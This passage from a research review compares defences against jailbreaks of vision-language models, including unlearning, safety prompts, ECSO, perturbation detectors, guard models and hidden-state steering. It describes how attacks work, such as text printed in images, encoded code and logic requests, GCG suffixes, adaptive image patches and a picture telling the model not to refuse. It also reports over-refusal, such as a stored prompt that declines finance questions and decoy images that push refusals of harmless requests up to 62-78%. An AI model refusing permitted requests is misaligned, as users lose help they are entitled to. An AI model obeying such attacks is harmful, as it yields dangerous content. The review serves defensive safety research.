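Another option is to train without refusals as labels. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, tune VLMs on neutral descriptions of threatening images, with the aim of making the model more cautious in general. Chen, Yao and colleagues themselves recommend unlearning, in the two forms shown in the table. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the harmful examples as rejected answers with no chosen counterpart and lowers their probability relative to the original model. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's hidden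 states on harmful inputs. Its loss is

ℓᵤ = ‖M(x) − c·v‖²

where M(x) is the hidden state at a chosen layer, v a fixed random vector and c a scaling factor. Training pulls the model's internal picture of a harmful request towards noise, while the loss on ordinary data holds the rest in place. Accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 78.5% to 77.0%.

The unlearned models hold up much better under rewording, but they have not learned to recognise harm. Chen, Yao and colleagues found that the RMU model refused only 4.8% of harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 94%. This protects against misuse, but a user with a borderline question gets an off-topic reply and no explanation. The comparison also somewhat favours unlearning, because the rewording targets a cue that VLGuard's refusal labels create and that unlearning uses much less. An adaptive attacker would look for a weakness specific to the unlearned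 model.

Chen, Yao and colleagues tried one other attack, GCG, which succeeded only 2.3% of the time against RMU and 5.5% against VLGuard with mixed tuning. Yin and colleagues had measured 79% for GCG against a VLGuard-tuned LLaVA-7B, but they attacked the tuned model directly. Chen, Yao and colleagues computed a single suffix on the original LLaVA and reused it on every defended version, so their low figure for RMU is little evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who has the unlearned weights.

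## The case for checks placed around an unchanged model

Many people who deploy a VLM can't retrain it. A company that builds a product on a commercial model can send text and images to the vendor's interface and get answers back, but it doesn't have the weights. *AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason to leave the model alone and put the defence around it. The other is that retraining takes computing power and labelled examples, and each new kind of attack may require another round.

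VLGuard showed that safety fine-tuning needs only modest computing power for small open models, but Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* that collecting the training examples is laborious and may still leave some attacks uncovered.

They also argue that VLMs can already judge harm well if asked in the right way. They paired each of 1,110 harmful typed requests with an irrelevant, harmless image. Four of five VLMs gave a harmless answer only about 20% of the time with the image, but all five did so nearly every time without it. They then had the VLMs classify 1,000 answers that LLaVA-1.5-7B had written, half of them unsafe. LLaVA itself and one other model were right more than 95% of the time, with or without the image. A model can therefore write a harmful answer and still recognise it as harmful when asked.

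A nature scene made almost no difference on average to the newer models in MMJailBench, so the effect of a harmless image has probably shrunk since 2024.

### Safety prompts

The simplest check is an extra instruction placed before the user's request. AdaShield-S, the version of AdaShield with a fixed prompt, tells the model to examine the image for text or objects that suggest harm, and then to consider the image and the request together. The model should reply "I am sorry" if it finds harm and carry out the request otherwise.

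On LLaVA-1.5-13B, this prompt lowered FigStep's ASR from 70% to 26% and MM-SafetyBench's from 76% to 24%. Without the sentence about carrying out safe requests, the MM-Vet score of another model, CogVLM, fell from 45.9 to 14.3. Even with that sentence, MiniGPT-v2's score dropped from 14.8 to 1.4, which made it useless for ordinary questions.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that the prompt has to specify the reply. When they left out "I am sorry" and only told the model not to engage, the attack success rate of MM-SafetyBench on CogVLM rose from 16% to 75%. Part of that rise may come from the scorer, which looked for stock refusal phrases and would have counted a refusal in other words as a successful attack. The benefit of the full prompt is better supported, because a recheck by a GPT model also showed a drop on LLaVA, from 68% to 21%.

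A single prompt has to cover every kind of harm, and AdaShield-S did worst on legal, economic and health topics. The adaptive version, AdaShield-A, builds a pool of specialised prompts in advance:

1. Give the model a harmful query with the current safety prompt in front. If it refuses, go to step 4.
2. Pass the failed prompt and the harmful answer to a second language model, the defender, which writes a better prompt.
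3. Try the new prompt, and return to step 2 if the model still complies.
4. Test the prompt on a small set of other harmful queries. Keep it if fewer than 80% of them succeed, and store it alongside the query that produced it.

When a new input arrives, the system encodes its text and image with CLIP, a model that maps both into comparable vectors, and joins the results into one vector z. It does the same for each stored query, giving z₁, z₂ and so on, and finds the closest match:

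k = argmaxᵢ cos(z, zᵢ)

If cos(z, zₖ) is above 0.7, the system puts prompt k in front of the request. Otherwise it adds nothing.

This lowered the two rates on LLaVA further, to 10% for FigStep and 15% for MM-SafetyBench, and MM-Vet scores stayed within about a point of the undefended models' scores. The matching contributed little to safety, since drawing prompts at random from the pool raised the MM-SafetyBench rate only to 18%. Its main benefit is probably that it leaves unfamiliar, harmless queries alone.

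The MM-Vet scores would also barely reflect the over-refusal, because the benchmark tests skills such as recognition and arithmetic. MM-SafetyBench counts financial, legal and health advice among its harmful topics, and one of the stored prompts has the model decline anything related to finance. Someone who uploads a bank statement and asks about a charge might be refused.

### Describing the picture and asking again

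Gou and colleagues' method, ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), uses the two abilities they measured. The model F answers a request x about an image v as usual and then judges its own answer. If it finds the answer harmful, it describes the image in words and answers again from the description alone. The table shows this process for two queries. One is a question about where two elephants are in a photograph, and the other is a typed request for the steps of an activity, with a phrase about hacking into a bank account printed in the image.

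| Step | Computation | Harmless query | Harmful query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer | ỹ = F(v, x) | Gives the positions | Lists steps for the hacking |
| 2. Judge the answer | s = F(v, x, ỹ) | "No" (not harmful), so the user gets ỹ | "Yes" |
| 3. Describe the image | c = F(v, x) | Only after a false alarm: a caption with the positions | A caption that repeats the printed phrase |
| 4. Answer without the image | y = F(c, x) | Only after a false alarm: an answer based on the caption | A refusal |

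Each call to F uses a different prompt, and the one in step 4 asks for a harmless and ethical answer.

A miss in step 2 defeats the whole defence, because the user then gets the original answer. In *JailGuard*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reused ECSO's detector on MiniGPT-4 and found that it caught only 34% of image attacks. However, they used it to judge inputs, whereas ECSO judges finished answers, which should be easier. The judgement also depends on the model. The 95% accuracy is for two of the five VLMs, and for answers written by LLaVA.

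Step 2 raised false alarms on between 0 and 4.6% of the questions in three tests of ordinary ability. These do limited damage because the user still gets an answer, but the caption has to contain the right details. When Gou and colleagues asked for a general description instead of a relevant one, the caption left out where the elephants stood and the final answer was wrong.

For a harmful query, step 3 turns the printed phrase into text, which the language model is able to refuse. If the caption played down the harm, the request in step 4 would look innocent, though the model would also have less information to answer it with. Keeping the image in step 4 weakens the defence. On the harmful requests with unrelated images, the share of harmless answers fell from 91.8% to 85.6%.

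Step 4 can be no better than the underlying language model at refusing harmful requests. When LLaVA-1.5-7B received MM-SafetyBench's malware requests as text, it gave harmless answers to only 48% of them. Gou and colleagues left out five of the benchmark's 13 topics because text-only models handled them badly, so their results cover the topics on which ECSO had the best chance of working. On the remaining eight, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers by 37.6 points, to 86.4%, for images that combine a generated scene with printed text.

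ECSO can also generate training data. Gou and colleagues replaced the answers in VLGuard with ones ECSO produced, and LLaVA tuned on this version was safer on MM-SafetyBench than LLaVA tuned on the original. A developer with the weights could use ECSO once to make the data, then run the tuned model without it. In most categories, though, running ECSO directly was safer than training on its output.

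### Disturbing the input

An attack that depends on exact pixel values or a carefully arranged prompt may stop working when the input changes slightly, while an ordinary question usually gets much the same answer. JailGuard turns this difference into a test:

1. Make several altered copies of the input, eight by default. For an image, rotate it, blur it or reduce its number of colours.
2. Run the model on every copy and convert each answer into a vector Vᵢ.
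3. Compute the similarity Sᵢⱼ = cos(Vᵢ, Vⱼ) for every pair, and divide each row by its sum to get a distribution Qᵢ.
4. Measure how far apart the distributions are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Qᵢ‖Qⱼ) = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) log[Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k)].
5. Flag the input if any divergence reaches a threshold, 0.025 for images, or if every answer is a refusal.

Suppose two of three copies get the same harmful answer, and the third gets a refusal whose similarity to the others is 0.5. The rows become (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for the first two copies and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) for the third. The divergence of the first row from the last is about 0.19, far above the threshold. If all three answers had a similarity of 0.95 to one another, the largest divergence would be about 0.001.

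Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on MiniGPT-4 with 400 image attacks, half of them computed and half using printed text, and 600 harmless inputs. It caught 88% of the attacks. Its precision of 74% implies that it flagged 124 of the harmless inputs, or about one in five. These figures may overstate its performance, because the team chose the alterations and the threshold on 70% of the same data.

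Open-ended requests can cause false alarms when a check compares a model's answers to altered copies of the same input. A model asked to suggest names for a group chat gives different names each time, so its answers diverge even without an attack. Using more copies catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms, and accuracy peaked at between 6 and 14 copies. The method misses requests near the edge of what the model refuses, because the model keeps answering them however the input is altered.

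**CIDER** also disturbs the image but doesn't need the model's answers. Xu and colleagues introduced it in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024). A computed image can carry a signal that brings it closer to the harmful text in the encoder's vector space, and removing the noise should weaken that signal. CIDER therefore encodes the text t and the image i, denoises the image, and calculates

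δ = cos(t, i_denoised) − cos(t, i_original)

It flags the input if the lowest δ is below a threshold τ. For example, if denoising reduces the similarity from 0.30 to 0.22, δ is −0.08.

CIDER has little to detect when an image contains no computed noise. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested it on harmful requests that had been encoded and then rendered as images. A random attack had a lower δ than a random harmless input 51.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless inputs, CIDER caught 1% of attacks. Xu and colleagues designed it for optimisation-based attacks and left other kinds to future work. They also acknowledged that it reduces performance on normal tasks.

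### Guard models

A separate guard model can detect harm without relying on the model under attack. MLLM-Protector, by Pi, Han and colleagues (2024), places two models after the VLM. A harm detector checks the finished answer, and a detoxifier rewrites it if the detector finds harm. Checking the output avoids the gap in safety training on images, because the answer is text whatever form the request took.

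The base model stays unchanged, but the guard needs training, so some of the work of collecting harmful examples remains. A guard can also fail on topics that its training covered poorly. When Wang, Liu and colleagues tested MLLM-Protector on LLaVA's answers, its detector was right only 4.3% of the time in the pornography category of MM-SafetyBench.

Newer guards read images as well as text, so they can screen the request before the VLM answers. Meta's Llama Guard 4, from 2025, labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe and names the category of harm. GuardReasoner-VL, also from 2025, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A guard that reads text and images together may detect a request split between the two.

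JailDAM takes a different route and trains a detector without any examples of attacks. Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, start from a written policy on harmful content. GPT-4o expands it into a list of concepts, such as data breaches or tracking pixels under privacy, and CLIP encodes these into a memory bank P. For each input S, the detector computes how strongly the text and the image match every stored concept:

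Z = softmax( E(S) · Pᵀ / √d )

Here E is the CLIP encoder and d is the length of its vectors. An autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, learns to reproduce these match scores for harmless inputs only. It rebuilds patterns unlike its training data poorly, so JailDAM flags an input when the reconstruction error is high. JailDAM also updates the memory during use. When an input matches a concept strongly enough, JailDAM replaces the least-used entry with the part of the input that the closest concepts do not account for.

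Nian and colleagues compared it with JailGuard and with LlavaGuard, a guard model trained on images that human experts had labelled. The scores below are AUROC values, which give the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|
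| JailDAM | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 0.743 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| LlavaGuard-13B | 0.386 | 0.341 | 0.435 |
| JailGuard (MiniGPT-4, 13B) | 0.471 | 0.518 | 0.803 |

JailDAM leads by a wide margin, but the test was probably easy. All the harmless inputs came from MM-Vet, and FigStep's pictures of printed lists look very different from most of what MM-Vet contains. A detector could separate the two by style without recognising harm. High reconstruction error means an input is unusual, and harmless inputs can be unusual too. The paper's own figures also vary. In its test of the memory updates, JailDAM scored 0.945 on FigStep and 0.873 on JailBreakV-28K with the updates on, and the scores fell to 0.838 and 0.853 with them off.

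JailGuard's results here are much worse than in its own paper. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used only attacks they had confirmed to work on MiniGPT-4, and they tuned the settings on similar data. JailGuard's near-chance score on FigStep also fits how the method works, since large printed words usually stay readable after a slight blur.

### An unrelated image can help

In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (August 2026) found that adding a picture can make a VLM safer. They tested typed attacks that disguise a harmful request as a code-completion task or a problem in formal logic. They ran 100 such requests on each of five commercial models, with and without an unrelated image, which they call a decoy. The standard decoy was a white strip with a printed sentence about a mountain landscape.

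Without the decoy, ECSO did almost nothing against these attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the code attack succeeded 83% of the time both with no defence and with ECSO alone. Adding the decoy to ECSO cut that rate to 10%, and on GPT-4o mini it cut the rate from 68% to 4%. The drop was at least 20 percentage points in eight of the ten combinations of model and attack. In one of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the code attack, Anthropic's own filter had already stopped nearly every attempt.

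The decoy alone barely changed the attack success rate, and a blank white image worked about as well as the printed sentence, so the image's content can't be the cause. The effect also appeared on three open models that ran without a vendor filter, though it was much weaker on Qwen2.5-VL-7B (7 to 13 points) than on InternVL3-8B (24 to 45 points).

Zhang, Guan and colleagues hypothesize that ECSO's check runs only when an image is present. That would fit its design, since ECSO was built to remove an image and a text-only request has none. The decoy would then work just by triggering the check, and developers should be able to get most of the benefit by having the model judge its answers to text-only requests as well.

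Attaching a decoy image to every request is impractical because, even without ECSO, it raised refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 62% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 11% to 78% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The reason is unclear. If images made these models more cautious in general, the decoy alone should also have stopped more attacks, unless the attacks' disguise kept the models from recognising the harm.

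The team therefore tried attaching the decoy only when a small language model classified the request as encoded. This kept refusals of harmless requests at 5% to 11% on three models. The classifier caught nearly all the code attacks, and their attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 89% to 10%. It caught only 12% to 16% of the logic problems, so their success rate fell only from 49% to 42%.

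An attacker who controls the image can also use it to target the captioning step. On GPT-4o mini, a picture containing an instruction not to refuse raised the attack success rate against the defended model from 6% to 24%. The rate without a defence was 78%. That test used 50 requests and one model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues don't call the decoy a robust defence, and they caution against comparing their absolute rates with those in other papers, because code-attack rates differed by a factor of two to four depending on the scorer.

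### Combining checks

One objection to these methods is that each suits one family of attacks, so an attacker can switch to one the defender hasn't covered. AdaShield targets generation-based attacks, and *MMJ-Bench* (2024) tested it only on those. CIDER targets computed images.

Supporters of these checks reply that they can be layered, since none of them changes the model. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (2025), a survey of attacks on VLMs, describes safety prompts as an independent layer that works alongside output checks and training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, propose adding consistency checks on the input, safer decoding and a review of the output to a model that has had safety training.

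Combining checks catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. If one check misses 20% of attacks and another misses 30%, and their misses are unrelated, only 6% of attacks get past both. But if each check flags 5% of harmless requests, and these false alarms are also unrelated, together they flag almost 10%. The JailGuard paper warns that simply combining detectors can produce many false positives.

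The misses may also be related, because an attacker can try the same request in several forms. In *Blind, Not Weak*, CIDER blocked up to 9% of attack inputs, but every harmful behaviour that got through without it still got through in some other form. CIDER therefore added no protection against an attacker who kept trying.

Checks can also interact. Zhang, Guan and colleagues tried the decoy together with SAGE, a safety prompt that has the model analyse each request in two stages. GPT-4o mini refused 59% of harmless requests with SAGE alone, 20% with the decoy alone, and 88% with both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 62% with the decoy alone and 22% with both. A developer therefore has to test each combination on the model that will use it.

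## The case for correcting the model's internal state as it answers

Supporters of this approach argue that a VLM's language model can still refuse harmful requests, as it does when they are text only, but that adding an image shifts its hidden states away from the region where refusal starts. If they are right, a defence can measure this shift while the model reads a request and reverse it, without changing the weights. This requires access to the model's internals as it runs, which customers of a commercial interface don't have.

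Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) give the simplest evidence in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They put 1,110 harmful typed requests to LLaVA-1.5-7B, each with a harmless image that wasn't needed to answer the request. The model gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of them, compared with 56.9% when the image was blank and 1.9% when there was no image. The weights were the same throughout, so the forgetting that Zong and colleagues attribute to visual training can't explain the gap.

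The gap is probably smaller on newer models, given how little blank images mattered in MMJailBench.

### Three explanations of the movement

Liu, Shang and colleagues think that safety training taught the language model to refuse only in the part of its hidden-state space that text-only inputs occupy. In their view, inputs with images fall outside that part because developers train the vision encoder and the language model separately. In a two-dimensional plot of final-layer states, text-only requests formed one cluster, and requests with a real, blank or noisy image formed another. The plot confirms that images move the hidden states, but it is weak evidence about why the model complies, since a shift that every image causes may have nothing to do with safety.

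In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue more specifically that the image shifts the model's internal representation of a harmful request towards those of harmless ones, so the model misjudges it as safe. They trained linear classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time when a caption replaced the picture, but only about 65% of the time with the picture itself. A classifier trained on captioned requests and tested on requests with pictures labelled about 95% of the harmless requests as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones.

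Zou and colleagues also compared the shift an image causes in the model's internal state with a safety direction, which runs from the average state for harmful text to the average state for harmless text. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.7 for attacks that succeeded and below 0.2 for attacks that failed.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, dispute this explanation because of the requests used to support it. In those requests, the user asks how to do "this activity", and only the picture shows what it is. The wording has changed as well as the picture, so the picture's own effect is unclear. Harms such as fraud are also hard to depict, and a model may fail to refuse because it doesn't understand what the user wants.

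Wei and colleagues therefore kept the harm explicit in the text and added pictures. They conclude that the model detects the harm but enters a separate jailbreak state in which refusal does not start. In LLaVA's hidden states, they found three distinct groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. Linear classifiers separated the three almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings, including one that gave steps for breaking into a device and then added that hacking is illegal.

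The warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team counted phrases such as "please note that", which are common in ordinary answers. The separation of harmless from harmful requests may also partly reflect differences in style, since the harmless requests came from a general collection of questions about photographs and the harmful ones from attack benchmarks. Style is a weaker explanation for the separation of refused from answered requests, because both groups came from the same benchmarks.

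The best evidence comes from changing the hidden states directly. Wei and colleagues took harmful requests that LLaVA had refused and shifted their hidden states in the direction from refusals to jailbreaks. A shift half the size of the one a typical jailbreak causes made the model answer 68% of the requests, and a full-sized shift made it answer 80%. Shifts of equal size in a random direction worked at most 1.6% of the time. The direction clearly affects whether the model refuses, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model had recognised the harm.

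Both explanations could be right about different attacks. A failure to recognise the harm is more plausible when only the picture conveys it than when the text states it openly, which leaves the model little to misperceive. Li and colleagues found that some models seldom refuse requests in which only the picture conveys the harm.

### Subtracting the movement

Each team turned its explanation into a correction of nearly the same form:

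new state = h − α·s·u

Here h is the hidden state of the last input token at a given layer, u is a direction of length 1, s is the size of the image's shift along u, and α sets how much of the shift to remove. All three methods normally use α = 1. They differ in how they estimate u and s.

| Method | Direction u | Size s |
|---|---|---|
| CMRM (Liu, Shang and colleagues) | From the text-only state to the state with a blank image, for each request or as the main trend over many requests | The length of that difference |
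| ShiftDC (Zou and colleagues) | From the average harmful text request to the average harmless one | The part of the shift along u, measured against a caption of the picture |
| JRS-Rem (Wei and colleagues) | From the average refused request to the average jailbreak, both with pictures | The part of the shift along u, measured against the same request without the picture |

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. A request has the state (4, 0) as text and (1, 4) with an image, so the shift is (−3, 4), which has length 5. The direction of the shift is (−0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 5 along it gives

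(1, 4) − 5·(−0.6, 0.8) = (4, 0)

which is the text-only state. Now suppose the estimated direction is (0, 1) instead. Subtracting 5 gives (1, −1), which overshoots on the second number and leaves the first uncorrected.

Restoring the text-only state exactly would make the model lose everything the image contributed. CMRM avoids this by measuring the shift with a blank image, so the model should keep whatever the real image adds beyond a blank one. ShiftDC and JRS-Rem avoid it by removing only the part of the shift that lies along u. In the example, the part along (0, 1) is 4, so they would subtract 4 from the second number and get (1, 0). This result is ideal if the second number affects refusal and the first describes the picture.

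JRS-Rem applies the correction only if s divided by the length of the whole shift is above 0.2. In the example, the ratio is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, so it would apply the correction. Wei and colleagues found that the ratio tends to be above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless requests. On LLaVA, removing the threshold lowered the attack success rate by at most about one percentage point but cut accuracy on ScienceQA, a test of school science questions, from 64.0% to 59.3%.

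The size of the correction matters most for CMRM, which removes the whole blank-image shift. Liu and colleagues found that setting α = 2 pushed the hidden states past the text-only cluster and made the model malfunction. Their paper's formulas are also inconsistent about the sign of the correction. Only one sign moves the state back towards text, and it matches their plots.

ShiftDC shares a weakness with ECSO in that it needs a caption for every picture. If the caption leaves out a harmful detail, the comparison state and the measured shift are both wrong. But the picture stays in the input, so the model loses less visual information from a poor caption than it does in ECSO.

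### How the subtraction methods compare

Wei and colleagues ran five defences on the same models and counted an answer as harmful only if at least two of three scorers marked it harmful. The scorers were a list of refusal phrases and two classifiers, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4. The figures below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with openly harmful text and pictures that combine a generated scene with printed words. RedTeam2K contains 2,000 harmful requests. MME tests models with yes-or-no questions about images and has a maximum score of 2,800.

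| Defence | HADES, ASR | MM-SafetyBench, ASR | RedTeam2K, ASR | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% | 49.8% | 32.1 | 64.0% | 1,755 |
| AdaShield | 29.0% | 35.3% | 22.2% | 27.3 | 39.5% | 1,292 |
| ECSO | 31.6% | 23.1% | 28.6% | 30.1 | 57.8% | 1,506 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 45.7% | 42.5% | 30.0 | 64.1% | 1,573 |
| CMRM | 74.5% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 15.3 | 45.2% | 680 |
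| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% | 31.6 | 64.0% | 1,755 |

JRS-Rem had the lowest attack success rate on all three benchmarks and almost no effect on utility. Its direction came from HADES examples, but its results depended little on that choice, since directions from the other two benchmarks changed the rates by less than two points. Removing an equal amount along a random direction left the HADES rate at 84.2%, so the benefit comes from the particular direction rather than from disturbing the hidden states in general.

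The other methods do worse in this comparison than in their own papers. Wei and colleagues ran ECSO without its first check, so it answered every question from a caption, including the harmless ones. They used the fixed-prompt version of AdaShield. They found that CMRM lowered the ScienceQA score by 19 points, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a drop of only 2, from 68.0% to 66.1%. CMRM's effect on safety also varied between models. On ShareGPT4V-7B, another open VLM, it lowered the MM-SafetyBench rate from 73.1% to 12.3%.

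ShiftDC's results vary widely between research teams. With ShiftDC applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B, and with the same kind of MM-SafetyBench picture, the attack success rate was 43.6% in Zou and colleagues' tests, 45.7% in the table above and 14.5% in a third team's tests. The three teams used different scorers, and Wei and colleagues used the more explicit wording of the requests.

JRS-Rem was less effective on LLaVA when the harm was only in the picture. The rate on HADES fell from 67.0% to 35.3%, compared with 12.4% for openly harmful text. LLaVA may sometimes fail to recognise harm in a picture, which would limit JRS-Rem because it corrects a failure to refuse. But on InternVL-Chat-19B the rate for such requests fell from 67.7% to 3.6%, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

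JRS-Rem had little to correct in more recent models. It lowered the HADES rate from 14.9% to 2.8% on Qwen2-VL-7B, from 11.1% to 2.0% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 2.4% to 0.9% on Qwen3-VL-8B. It is useful on all three, but the large gains in the table were on an older and weaker model.

Wei and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knew the weights, the directions and the threshold. The attacker computed a patch, covering a quarter of the image, designed to make LLaVA comply without triggering the correction. On 100 requests, the best of three such attacks succeeded 14% of the time. A patch computed without knowledge of the defence succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 79% when no defence was running. One of the three informed attacks succeeded only 6% of the time, less often than the uninformed one. An attacker who knows more should be able to do at least as well, so the search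 probably missed stronger patches.

JRS-Rem has nothing to subtract when a request comes without an image, so it can't stop the many text-only attacks that succeeded in MMJailBench.

### Removing a direction, or weakening image tokens

Han, Seol and colleagues (2026), in *Two Birds, One Projection*, avoid having to choose α. They argue that the strength of the shift varies between requests, so a method with a fixed coefficient will remove too much from some and too little from others. Their method, TBOP, collects the shifts that a blank image causes over many requests and extracts the main directions with a standard matrix decomposition. These become the columns of a matrix V. TBOP then removes everything the final hidden state contains along those directions:

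new state = h − V Vᵀ h

TBOP doesn't need a second run of the model to measure the shift. In the earlier example with the single direction (−0.6, 0.8), it changes the state with the image from (1, 4) to (2.56, 1.92). It would also change the text-only state (4, 0) to (2.56, 1.92), so it removes the difference caused by the image. The result still differs from the original text-only state, because that state also had a component along the direction, which TBOP deleted. Han and colleagues assume that an undistorted state has no component along these directions. Where that assumption is false, the projection may delete information that the model uses.

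In tests by Han and colleagues, the correction cut the HADES rate from 39.1% to 5.5%, while scores on ordinary tasks rose from 41.9 to 44.0 on MM-Vet and from 1,715 to 1,870 on MME. They attribute the rise to reducing a bias that harms both safety and usefulness. The blank-image shift pointed in similar directions for harmful requests and ordinary questions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6. When they strengthened the shift, the model gave step-by-step answers to harmful requests and answered "No" to every yes-or-no question. If they are right, a defence can make a model safer without making it less useful.

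Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, change the image tokens and let the hidden state follow. They first find a refusal direction d from 32 harmful and 32 harmless text prompts, pointing from the harmful average to the harmless one. When a request arrives, each visual token gets a weight between 0 and 1, starting at 1. The method, DTR, then adjusts the weights w to minimise

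L(w) = f(w)·d / ‖d‖ + λ ‖f(1) − f(w)‖

where f(w) is the last token's hidden state under the weights w, and f(1) is the original state. Lowering the first term moves the state towards refusal. The second term, with λ = 0.1, penalises large changes. About four steps are enough, and the method then drops the visual tokens with the lowest weights.

This works without a caption because it relies on attacks moving further towards refusal than harmless requests do. An attack hides a harmful request, so reducing the influence of the right tokens should expose it, while a harmless request has nothing to expose. Jiang, Liang and colleagues compared 100 HADES attacks with 100 MM-Vet questions and found that the attacks moved much further towards refusal.

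On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DTR lowered the success rate of the strongest HADES attack from 80.8% to 9.1%, compared with 10.3% for AdaShield and 32.4% for ShiftDC. DTR and AdaShield differed more in utility. On a LLaVA model built on Llama 2, the MM-Vet score for recognising what is in an image stayed at 50.3 with DTR but fell to 36.2 with AdaShield. DTR did lower the mathematics score, from 29.2 to 23.8.

Jiang, Liang and colleagues argue that an attacker faces a trade-off, because the tokens that suppress refusal differ from those that carry the meaning, and strengthening one kind weakens the other. They tested this only by switching off groups of tokens according to weight, and left tests against images designed to defeat DTR to future work.

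### Correcting the choice of words

Two methods act at decoding. CoCA, from Gao, Pi and colleagues (2024), in *CoCA*, starts from the observation that a safety prompt makes a VLM somewhat more careful about images. They take this as a sign that the model's caution survives in a weakened form. CoCA strengthens the prompt's effect without lengthening the prompt. At every step the model computes its logits, the raw scores for each possible token, once with the safety prompt and once without it. CoCA then uses

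adjusted logit = ℓ_with + α (ℓ_with − ℓ_without)

with α = 4. Suppose the logit for "Sorry" is 2 with the prompt and 1 without it, while for "Sure" it is 3 with the prompt and 3.5 without it. The prompt alone isn't enough, because "Sure" still wins by 3 to 2. After the adjustment, "Sorry" has 2 + 4·1 = 6 and "Sure" has 3 − 4·0.5 = 1, so the answer begins with a refusal.

Gao and colleagues tested LLaVA-7B on requests about illegal activities printed as text in the image. The attack success rate was 52.5% with no defence, 36.0% with the safety prompt and 17.5% with CoCA. When a generated scene was added to the printed text, CoCA lowered the rate only from 71.1% to 62.8%. CoCA works by amplifying the safety prompt's effect, which was small on those images.

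CoCA also amplifies a prompt's bad effects. When the team replaced a short rule against illegal activities with one that listed examples, the rate was 41.2% with the prompt alone and 54.6% with CoCA, slightly worse than with no defence. In Jiang, Liang and colleagues' tests, CoCA lowered the MM-Vet recognition score from 50.3 to 28.7, although Gao and colleagues say it preserves the model's abilities. The same amplification may explain this drop, since Zou and colleagues found that AdaShield's safety prompt pushes the hidden states of both harmless and harmful requests towards the harmful side.

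Immune, which Ghosal and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a separate reward model in place of a safety prompt. At each step the reward model rates how safe the answer would be with each candidate token added. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) gives the score for a candidate y as

S(y) = log π(y | s) + λ R(s, y)

where s is the input plus the answer so far, π is the undefended model's probability and R is the safety reward. A token that the model favours can lose to one that leads to a safer answer. Because Immune keeps scoring, it can also steer an answer away from harm after a compliant opening.

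Its developers proved a bound on how much safety an attack can cost. The gap in the bound is the safety reward of an ideal model on ordinary prompts minus the reward of the defended model on attack prompts:

gap ≤ R_max √[(R̄ − R_min) / 2ω] + β·KL(π* ‖ π)

R_max is the highest possible reward, and R̄ and R_min are the average and lowest rewards over ordinary prompts. The number ω measures how closely the attacker's prompts must resemble ordinary ones. The second term, which covers the defence itself, is small if the undefended model π is already close to the ideal model π* in Kullback–Leibler divergence, or if β is small. A smaller β lets decoding depart further from π to gain reward.

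Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and R̄ − R_min is 0.5. With ω = 4, the first term is 0.25, so the attack can lower the reward by at most 0.25 plus the second term. With ω = 0.25, the first term is 1, which is already the largest possible drop, so the bound guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore useful only against attackers who stay fairly close to ordinary prompts. It also measures safety by the reward model's ratings, so it doesn't cover harm that the reward model fails to detect.

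In the developers' tests on several VLMs, Immune lowered the average attack success rate from 52.6% to 11.5%, compared with 24.6% for AdaShield and 35.0% for CoCA. The average MM-Vet score fell slightly, from 34.1 to 33.8. The tests used fixed sets of attacks and did not include an attacker who knew about the defence.

They also made one of the few direct comparisons of training-time and inference-time defences. Another team had trained a version of Qwen-VL with DPO, the preference method used in SPA-VL. They built Immune's reward from how that model's probabilities differed from the original's, so both defences drew on the same preferences. On JailBreakV-28K, the average attack success rate was 23.0% for the original model, 18.1% for the DPO model and 8.6% for the original model with Immune.

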